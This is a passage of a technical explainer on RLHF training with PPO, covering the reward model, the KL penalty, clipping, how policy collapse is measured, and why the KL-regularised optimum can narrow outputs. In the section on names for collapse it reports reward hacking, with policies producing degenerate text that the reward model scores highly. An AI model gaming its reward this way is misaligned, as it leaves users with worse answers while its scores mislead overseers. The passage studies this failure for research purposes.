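# Policy collapse in reinforcement learning from human feedback: why PPO training is prone to it and what DPO changes

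## How RLHF trains a language model with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token of internet text, which makes it fluent, but this is a different task from doing what a user wants. To address this, RLHF has people compare answers, trains a second network to predict their choices, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

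Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the first algorithm to make RLHF work at scale for chatbots. A characteristic failure of PPO is policy collapse, in which the model's outputs become repetitive, narrow or nonsensical, sometimes while the training score is still rising. The causes of collapse and most of the controls against them are spread across several parts of the PPO procedure.

### The three stages

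RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers later applied it to summarising text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and trained their InstructGPT models in three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Human labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In the second stage, labellers ranked several model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. These rankings were used to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The third stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the language model to raise the scores. Labellers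 preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, written π_θ, where θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The probability that it writes response y to prompt x is π_θ(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of each token in y given the prompt and the tokens before it. A frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning, called the reference model or π_ref, is kept throughout training.

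### From comparisons to a score

The raw material of the reward model is the preference pair: a prompt x, a response y_w that a person preferred, and a response y_l that the person passed over (w for winner, l for loser). A pair contains no score, only an order. To get from orders to scores, RLHF borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of y_w beating y_l is e^r(x, y_w) divided by the sum of e^r(x, y_w) and e^r(x, y_l). Dividing top and bottom by e^r(x, y_l), as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, do in their derivation, leaves an expression in the difference of the scores alone:

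P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

Training the reward model means finding scores that make the labellers' actual choices probable. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

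and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the network puts the preferred response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts that response one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They processed all the pairs from a prompt together, since shuffling them into one big dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass.

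This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. Xiao and Zhu point out that PPO uses the reward model to score single responses, although the model learns from comparisons. The scores are also estimates from noisy data. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time.

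### Reward minus distance

The obvious goal for the third stage would be the highest possible average score. RLHF subtracts a penalty from it:

J(θ) = E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over prompts x from the dataset and responses y sampled from the policy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, again averaged over prompts. β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

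For a single prompt, the KL divergence takes each possible response, computes the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages these logarithms using the policy's probabilities as weights. Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

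KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

A nat is simply the unit that comes with natural logarithms. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Now let the reward be 1 for A and 0 for B, and compare three policies under two values of β:

| Policy's probability of A | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
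| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

When β is 1, always answering A is worse than not training at all, but when β is 0.1, it is the best of the three options. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model.

KL divergence is not symmetric. With the policy first, as it is here, the penalty becomes severe when the policy puts a lot of probability on something the reference model almost never generates. If the reference model gave B only a 1% chance and the policy raised it to 90%, the divergence would be 3.8 nats, ten times the figure in the first example.

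Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the KL penalty in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. It discourages the policy from settling too early on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on. Most RLHF implementations still included the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It is no longer universal in related kinds of training. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from an accompanying course, describes a shift to a small fixed β, and to no KL penalty at all in the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, recent models built for tool use.

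### One iteration of PPO

PPO maximises this objective by repeating a short cycle, often thousands of times. Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states and actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token.

The cycle starts with the policy sampling a response to each prompt in a batch. The software records the probability the policy gave each token when generating it. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses at a time in their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model.

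Next the reward model gives each finished response a single score, which is added to the last token's reward. The KL penalty applies to every token. For each one, the software takes the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, multiplies it by β, and subtracts the result from that token's reward. For example, a response might have three tokens ("Canberra", a full stop and an end marker), with β at 0.1 and a reward-model score of 1.5. If the policy gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, that token's reward is −0.07. The full stop was equally likely under both models, so its reward is zero. The end marker had a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.8 under the reference model, so its penalty is negative, which adds 0.05 to the score. The total reward is 1.48. The penalties on a single response can add up to less than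 zero, but their average over many sampled responses is β times the KL divergence.

Almost any answer to an easy prompt might get a total of 1.48, so PPO trains another network, the critic, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come, penalties included. A token's advantage is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. In practice, PPO blends the observed rewards with the critic's later predictions to reduce noise. If the critic predicted 1.0 at the start of the Canberra answer, the first token has an advantage of about 0.48, and PPO will make it more likely. PPO makes tokens with negative advantages less likely.

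In the last part of the cycle, the policy takes several gradient steps on the batch. Lambert gives one to four as common practice. The critic trains at the same time, on the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The batch is then discarded, and the updated policy generates new responses.

All this requires four networks in memory, each typically a large language model in its own right:

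| Model | Starts as | Changes during PPO? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The supervised fine-tuned model | Yes | Writes the responses |
| Reference model | The same fine-tuned model | No | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | The product of the second stage | No | Scores each finished response |
| Critic | Usually a copy of the reward model | Yes | Predicts the reward still to come at each token |

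The models used in PPO training need not be the same size. InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for its largest policy, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Some later algorithms, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), omit the critic and compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

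### The clipped objective

Taking several steps on one batch saves computation, because generating text is slow. It also creates a problem. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the advantages describe a model that has already changed. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO around this difficulty. Repeated steps with the standard policy-gradient loss, they noted, often produced destructively large updates. Their remedy was to maximise

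L(θ) = E_t( min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ) )

E_t is the average over all tokens t in the batch, and A_t is the advantage of token t. The probability ratio ρ_t is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It equals 1 for every token before the first step. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. The original paper suggests an ε of 0.2. The min function takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products.

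"Canberra" had a probability of 0.6 when the policy sampled it, and its advantage was positive. Gradient steps raise that probability until it reaches 0.72, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that, the objective is flat, so this token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage had been negative, the token would have stopped contributing once its probability fell to 0.48. The min matters when updates driven by other tokens have moved this one the wrong way. If "Canberra" had fallen to 0.4 despite its positive advantage, the unclipped product would be smaller than the clipped one, and the gradient would still pull the probability back up. Schulman and colleagues describe the result as a pessimistic estimate, because it ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective.

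"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, below zero because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. Penalising the KL divergence between the old and new policies instead of clipping gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74. These tests used small networks controlling simulated bodies, so they are weak evidence about language models, but RLHF adopted the objective unchanged.

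Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse, partly because Xiao and Zhu use "reference" for the comparison model in both. Clipping compares the policy with the version that sampled the current batch, which is replaced at every iteration. The KL penalty compares the policy with π_ref, which stays fixed. If a token's probability starts at 5% and rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten iterations, it ends at 31%. Each increase is within the clipping range, so only the KL penalty measures the total change.

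### Online and offline training

PPO is an online method, meaning that it learns from responses that the current policy generates. Offline training uses a fixed dataset that exists before training starts, as in supervised fine-tuning or training a reward model on stored comparisons. RLHF with PPO therefore trains the policy online, using a reward model trained offline. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can collect fresh comparisons from the latest policy and train a new reward model on them, but most of their comparison data came from the supervised models. The distinction between online and offline is also less sharp in practice, because PPO reuses each batch for several steps and large systems often generate text on separate machines with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. Lambert therefore describes most such training as slightly off-policy, meaning that it learns from samples of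 a slightly different model.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023 as an offline method to optimize the same objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO trains the policy on stored preference pairs, without a separate reward model, a critic or sampling during training.

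## What policy collapse looks like and how it is measured

Researchers have no agreed definition of policy collapse and use at least five names for it, often loosely. One study of how fine-tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers has appeared both as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. In preference training, the names cover three problems: a policy may produce degenerate text that the reward model scores highly, narrow to a few kinds of answer, or suddenly become much worse at its task. "Model collapse" usually means the decline of models trained on text generated by other models, which is a separate problem.

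### Names for collapse

Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" for degenerate text that scores well. In their experiments, the policy learned particular response patterns that earned abnormally high scores from the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models often learn to write nonsense when reinforcement learning has no KL penalty. The paper classes this as reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

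Mode collapse is the usual name for narrowing. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and a collapsed policy keeps only a few of the peaks it started with. Each answer may be fine by itself, so the loss of variety is visible only when many answers are compared. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* describes models that steer unrhymed poems towards rhyme and cannot produce random numbers.

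Entropy collapse narrows the policy's choice of individual tokens. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defines it as an output distribution that becomes too peaked early in training, so that the policy becomes confined to a narrow set of outputs. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) uses "entropy collapse" and "diversity collapse" for closely related kinds of narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines finished answers, which can converge even when several different ones would be valid.

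Narrowing can sometimes be useful. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that assigns a 90% probability to the answer to a question being yes. It is better for the assistant to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once. Narrowing is harmful when the spread of answers itself matters, as with the balance of men and women in a set of stories.

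*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses a broader term, "distribution collapse", for a loss of both variety and fluency. It lists reports of this in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

Training collapse usually means a sudden loss of performance, which Zheng and colleagues compare to falling off a cliff. A slight change in a network's parameters can change its behaviour drastically, so one oversized update can ruin a working policy. If the reward also falls, this form of collapse is easy to notice.

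### Rising reward without better answers

Zheng and colleagues produced pattern collapse with a plain version of PPO, without the constraints they later tested. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model, with prompts drawn from a set of 20,000 queries about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The reward rose and the training loss settled smoothly, as they would in a successful run. But when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of the supervised model it started from, their judgments did not track the reward.

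The collapse did not show in the loss because PPO computes the loss from the reward model's scores and the critic's predictions. If the reward model overrates some type of answer, both parts of the loss can look normal while the policy produces more of that type and the critic learns to predict the high score.

While the reward and the human verdicts moved apart, the KL divergence from the reference model grew, responses became longer, and their perplexity fell, meaning that the policy assigned higher probability to the tokens it generated. The distribution of reward scores also changed shape and developed a long tail. Zheng and colleagues concluded that KL divergence, length and perplexity are better indicators of a run's stability than reward or loss.

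They also tried normalising the rewards and clipping them to between −0.3 and 0.3. This kept training stable for a while, but the same upward trends suggested that the policy would collapse in a longer run. Their eventual remedy was PPO-max, a more heavily constrained variant of PPO.

The warning signs also appear in stable runs. Answer length and perplexity shifted early in training in every version that Zheng and colleagues tried, perhaps because the reward model favoured longer, more predictable answers. A shift in either is a reason to read some of the policy's answers, but it doesn't prove collapse.

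### Less variety after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured narrowing directly. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They then compared the supervised version with the version after PPO, which used a β of 0.05. From each model they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and they scored the variety of each set in three ways:

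- The wording score counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length.
- The meaning score turns each summary into a vector that represents its content and measures how far apart the vectors lie.
- The logic score uses a classifier that judges whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another. More contradictions give a higher score.

GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries above the supervised model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in the training data. But the RLHF model's 16 summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. The two models' logic scores did not differ meaningfully.

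Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of language models, in five sizes. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, had these scores:

| Measure | 16 summaries of one post, supervised | 16 summaries of one post, RLHF | Summaries of different posts, supervised | Summaries of different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
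| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have a wording score of one in sixteen, or about 0.06. After RLHF, this model therefore wrote almost the same summary of a post every time.

The largest OPT model's summaries of different posts remained as varied as before. Smaller OPT models lost some variety. At 1.3 billion parameters, for example, the meaning score was 0.68 after RLHF and 0.73 without it. LLaMA also showed a small drop, which Kirk and colleagues took as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. The result for the largest OPT model suggests that this effect is weak compared with the narrowing on a single prompt.

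The reward model's preferences alone do not explain the loss of diversity. Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries for each post from the supervised model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. These summaries were about as varied across posts as ordinary supervised ones. The reward models for the three smallest OPT sizes matched people's preferences between summaries only 48% to 54% of the time, which is close to chance, yet the wording scores of those policies still fell from about 0.8 to about 0.15. PPO can apparently narrow a policy even when the reward carries almost no information about quality.

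Kirk and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher penalties gave less varied summaries of the same post, and generally worse ones. They did not establish why. A larger β should preserve variety, because the policy that maximises the objective approaches the supervised model as β grows. The cause may therefore lie in how PPO searches for that maximum.

These results are for short summaries. In initial tests on models trained to follow instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspected this was because their measures suit outputs of about a sentence. They also noted that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which distorts the comparison.

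### A collapse to four tokens

Collapse can also be fast and complete. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a failed attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, using about 280 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark. The reward was 1 if the software's tests passed and 0 otherwise, with no model of human preferences. Verma used GRPO, which has no critic, without a KL penalty.

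The reward climbed at first. But the policy's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and outputs that should have been multi-line code edits shrank to about four tokens. The training program kept running without an error.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p · ln p

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and p is each token's probability. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) averages this value over every position in a sample of responses to get one figure for the whole policy. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy is 0.42 nats when their probabilities are 85% and 15%, and 0.03 nats when they are 99.5% and 0.5%. Verma's policy went from moderate uncertainty to near-certainty about each next token.

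Verma attributes the collapse to a pass/fail reward on a task that the model almost never solved. Nearly every attempt scored zero, so training had few successes to reinforce, and a short, useless output scored no worse than a long failed one. RLHF is less exposed to this problem because a reward model gives different scores to different bad answers. The run is therefore only indirect evidence about RLHF, but it shows narrowing and a sudden loss of performance happening together.

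### What each metric detects

Training software can easily track entropy, KL divergence, perplexity, length and repetition throughout a run. Held-out quality, meaning the quality of answers to prompts not used in training, is harder to check because it requires human judges, a strong model or a set of tests.

| Metric | Degenerate text that scores well | Narrowing to a few answers | Sudden loss of performance |
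|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Falls if the text is formulaic; may miss varied nonsense | Detects it in single tokens; can miss answers that differ only in wording | Falls if the policy becomes deterministic, rises if it produces noise |
| KL divergence | Detects the drift but not whether the text is worse | Can miss it, because narrowing may add only a few nats | Often jumps, but cannot separate damage from useful change |
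| Perplexity of the policy's own text | Falls if the text is formulaic | Falls, with the same blind spots as entropy | Moves in the same direction as entropy |
| Response length | Detects padding | Misses it | Detects answers that stop at once or never end |
| Repetition | Detects loops within a response | Detects it when comparing several responses to one prompt | Misses short or garbled answers |
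| Held-out quality | Detects it | Misses it when each answer is good | Detects it |

Average token entropy can be low even when answers are varied. Suppose a policy chooses evenly among 20 different answers of 200 tokens each, and the first token determines which answer follows. That token has an entropy of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and the other 199 have none. The average is 0.015 nats, half the level in Verma's collapsed run. Average entropy can also be high when a policy varies its phrasing but always makes the same point. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures variety in tokens and in whole outputs separately, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently.

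KL divergence has a related weakness, because a severe loss of variety and a harmless habit can produce the same value. If the reference model chooses evenly among those 20 answers and the policy always gives the same one, the divergence is 3.0 nats for the whole response. It is also 3.0 nats if the policy's only change is to begin every answer with a greeting that the reference model used 5% of the time. KL divergence can also level off while the policy is collapsed, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out.

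Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a text. When the policy scores its own samples, perplexity carries much the same information as entropy: an average entropy of 0.42 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.5, and 0.03 to about 1.03. When the reference model scores the policy's text, perplexity tests fluency and rises if the text is gibberish. A sign of collapse can therefore be a fall in perplexity under the policy or a rise under the reference model.

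Responses can become longer or shorter when a policy collapses. They grew in Zheng and colleagues' run and shrank to almost nothing in Verma's. Counting repeated words can reveal a policy that loops or copies itself, but it misses paraphrases, so Kirk and colleagues also compared meanings.

No entropy level marks the start of collapse in every run. Verma also trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose entropy began at 0.188 and fell to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time learning had stalled. After several rounds of added constraints, the bug-fixing model still had an entropy of about 0.30 at step 146 and wrote full-length outputs, but it wasn't learning either. Its reward was flat, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test.

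Falling entropy can accompany improvement. Verma stopped one run on mathematics problems early because its entropy was low. When resumed, the run reached a validation score of 0.653, the highest of the methods compared. Verma calls this sharpening, in which the policy becomes more certain of good answers, and recommends checking held-out scores before stopping a run because of low entropy.

Held-out scores can also miss a loss of variety, because a judge normally sees one answer at a time. GPT-4 preferred the summaries from Kirk and colleagues' RLHF model even though that model had lost much of its variety. Detecting the loss requires sampling several answers to each prompt and measuring how much they differ. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, most standard RLHF training loops do not do this.

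## How the training objective itself favours narrow outputs

A policy can narrow even when nothing goes wrong in training. If the reward model matches people's preferences exactly and the algorithm finds the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, that policy may still give almost all its probability to one response. Whether it does depends on the rewards, the reference model and β.

### Maximising reward alone

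Without a KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is the expected reward, which is each response's probability times its reward, summed over all responses. Moving probability from any response to a higher-reward one raises this sum, however small the difference between their rewards. If two responses have rewards of 1.0 and 1.2, moving one percentage point of probability from the first to the second adds 0.002. The gains stop only when the highest-reward response has a probability of 1. If several responses tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good, including giving it all to one.

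Korbak and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in the objective, because the optimum would be the same even if the policy had tried every possible response and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, so a policy that maximises reward gives that answer every time.

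Korbak and colleagues give two reasons for preserving a model's whole distribution, though they accept that there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation or summarisation. First, the spread of a model's probabilities shows how uncertain it is, and in large models these estimates are often well calibrated. Second, methods that compare many sampled answers can give better results than taking the single most probable one.

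### The optimum with a KL penalty

With the penalty included, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · ( r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) )

where the sum runs over all responses y. Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) )

The expression under π(y) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing each value by their total, Z, fixes this:

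π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = −β · KL( π ‖ π* ) + β · ln Z

Z does not depend on the policy, so training can change only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the optimum this way in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and conclude that RLHF amounts to matching a target distribution.

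Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with these probabilities and rewards:

| | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.485 | 0.336 | 0.0003 |
| Response B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.296 | 0.251 | 0.0010 |
| Response C | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.220 | 0.414 | 0.9987 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.90 | | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.01 |

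When β is 1, C's weight is 0.1 × e^2, or 0.74. The weights of A and B are 1.63 and 1.00, so C's probability is 0.74 / 3.37, or 0.22. When β is 0.1, C's weight is 0.1 × e^20, or about 48.5 million, while the weights of A and B total about 62,000.

At the two larger values of β, the optimum is more varied than the reference model, because the best response was also the rarest and the reward makes it more common. The optimum collapses when β is small compared with the gaps between rewards. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and no single value of β prevents collapse for every reward model.

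Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian updating, which multiplies each option's prior probability by how well the option fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here π_ref is the prior and e^(r/β) measures the fit. If β is 1 and no reward is above zero, e^r lies between 0 and 1, and they treat it as the probability that a response counts as optimal. (Subtracting a constant from every reward can bring them all to zero or below without changing the optimum.) π* is then the distribution of the reference model's responses, given that they are optimal.

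In the example, A starts out six times as likely as C. When β is 1, the evidence favours C by a factor of e, or about 2.7, which leaves A about 2.2 times as likely as C. When β is 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which makes C about 3,700 times as likely as A. This is the same as applying the first update ten times, as if each repetition were new evidence.

In the Bayesian view, training can fail because the target distribution is poor or because the policy doesn't reach it. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety, which it does when β is large enough. In this example, the target itself has collapsed when β is 0.1.

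### Small reward gaps and inherited imbalances

GX-Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of any two responses under the optimum. Z cancels, leaving

ln( π*(y1) / π*(y2) ) = ln( π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2) ) + ( r(y1) − r(y2) ) / β

If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on β and the gap between their rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. When β is 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used for their summaries, the optimal policy makes that response 7.4 times as likely as the other. When β is 0.01, the factor is about 22,000. When β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is more than 10^43. At the two smaller values, the policy almost always chooses a response that people only slightly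 prefer. This matters for RLHF because a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, and some of the small gaps are errors.

The formula cannot explain why Kirk and colleagues' summaries became less varied at higher values of β.

When two responses have equal rewards, the second term of the formula is zero. This is common in training on mathematics problems, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. If the reference model is 15 times as likely to write one correct answer as another, the optimal policy is too, whatever the value of β. This explains why reinforcement learning fails to restore variety that the reference model lacks, but it does not explain a loss of variety, because correct answers that are equally likely under the reference model remain equally likely at the optimum.

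The inherited imbalance can be large. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspected that differences in length caused this, since each extra token lowers a response's probability.

If one of two responses has a higher reward but a lower reference probability, exactly one value of β makes them equally likely at the optimum. For A and C in the example, it is 1.0 / ln 6, or 0.56. Above that value A is more likely, and below it C is. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this relation in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, two of which had much higher rewards than their neighbours. By the formula, the more likely of the two should change at a β of 0.132, and in the trained policy it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. Because the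 balancing value differs between pairs, a single β cannot balance every pair of good responses to every prompt.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, by asking it to choose 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model used the required format, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several values of β and random seeds. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers in all but one run, usually 1, which the original model chose more often.

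That is more collapse than the optimum implies. Because the rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, and the formula gives no reason for a run to settle on 2. But the objective barely penalises a departure from this ratio. If the original model chose 1 in 60% of cases, a policy that always chooses 1 has a KL divergence of 0.51 nats, which lowers the objective by about 0.0005 reward points when β is 0.001. With so small a penalty, chance can determine which number a run settles on. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* also finds that an ideal update preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers, and it attributes the narrowing in real runs partly to accumulated sampling noise.

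### The direction of the KL divergence

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the policy's tendency to settle on a single kind of answer to RLHF's use of the reverse KL divergence, which has the policy as the first of its two distributions rather than the second, as in the forward KL divergence. When a simple model cannot match a target with two peaks, minimising the reverse divergence tends to fit the model to one peak, while minimising the forward divergence spreads it across both.

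GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit the target. A flexible model can fit both peaks, so minimising either divergence leads to the target if optimisation goes far enough. Using forward KL as the penalty in RLHF changes the target to β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three responses above, with β at 0.1, this target gives C a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.999. It is less extreme but still narrow, and it preserves the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded responses. The direction of the KL divergence may matter more in runs that stop well short of the optimum.

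### Rescaling the rewards

If the target is too narrow, one remedy is to change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. The user first sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses above it, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every good response y then receives the reward

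r(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the three-response example, let the threshold be 1.2 and β be 0.1. B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.2, while C's reward becomes 1.2 + 0.1 × ln 3, or 1.31. The optimum now gives B and C a probability of 0.44 each and A 0.12. To get this variety, MARA discards the 0.8 points by which C originally outscored B. It therefore suits tasks where all responses above the threshold are about equally good.

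In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often while still learning the format. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, another method that has no critic. For the test, they sampled ten answers to each new prompt and scored them with a different reward model:

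| Method | Test reward | Distinct answers out of ten | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Both versions of MARA had higher test rewards than GRPO and RLOO. The evidence on variety is weaker. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version's count clearly differs from RLOO's, and answers became less varied in meaning under every method. Ordinary training also reduced the distinct-answer count only slightly, so MARA had little lost variety to restore. On a drug-design task, MARA found an average of 6,834 high-scoring molecules in 10,000 attempts, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but the molecules were no more varied in their broad structure.

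Xiao and colleagues set a different target, in which the policy's probabilities match the preferences in the reward model. If people split 51% to 49% between two answers, the policy should too. This requires replacing the KL penalty with an entropy term, which removes the reference model's influence. Nothing then keeps the policy to natural language, so Xiao and colleagues applied the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and kept a KL penalty for the rest. When they trained Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

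### How common answers gain on rare ones

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces collapse to the way a policy climbs towards higher reward. The paper analyses a simplified policy that chooses directly among finished answers, called outcomes, and improves by gradient ascent on expected reward. If p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, then for any two outcomes i and j

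rate of change of ln( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

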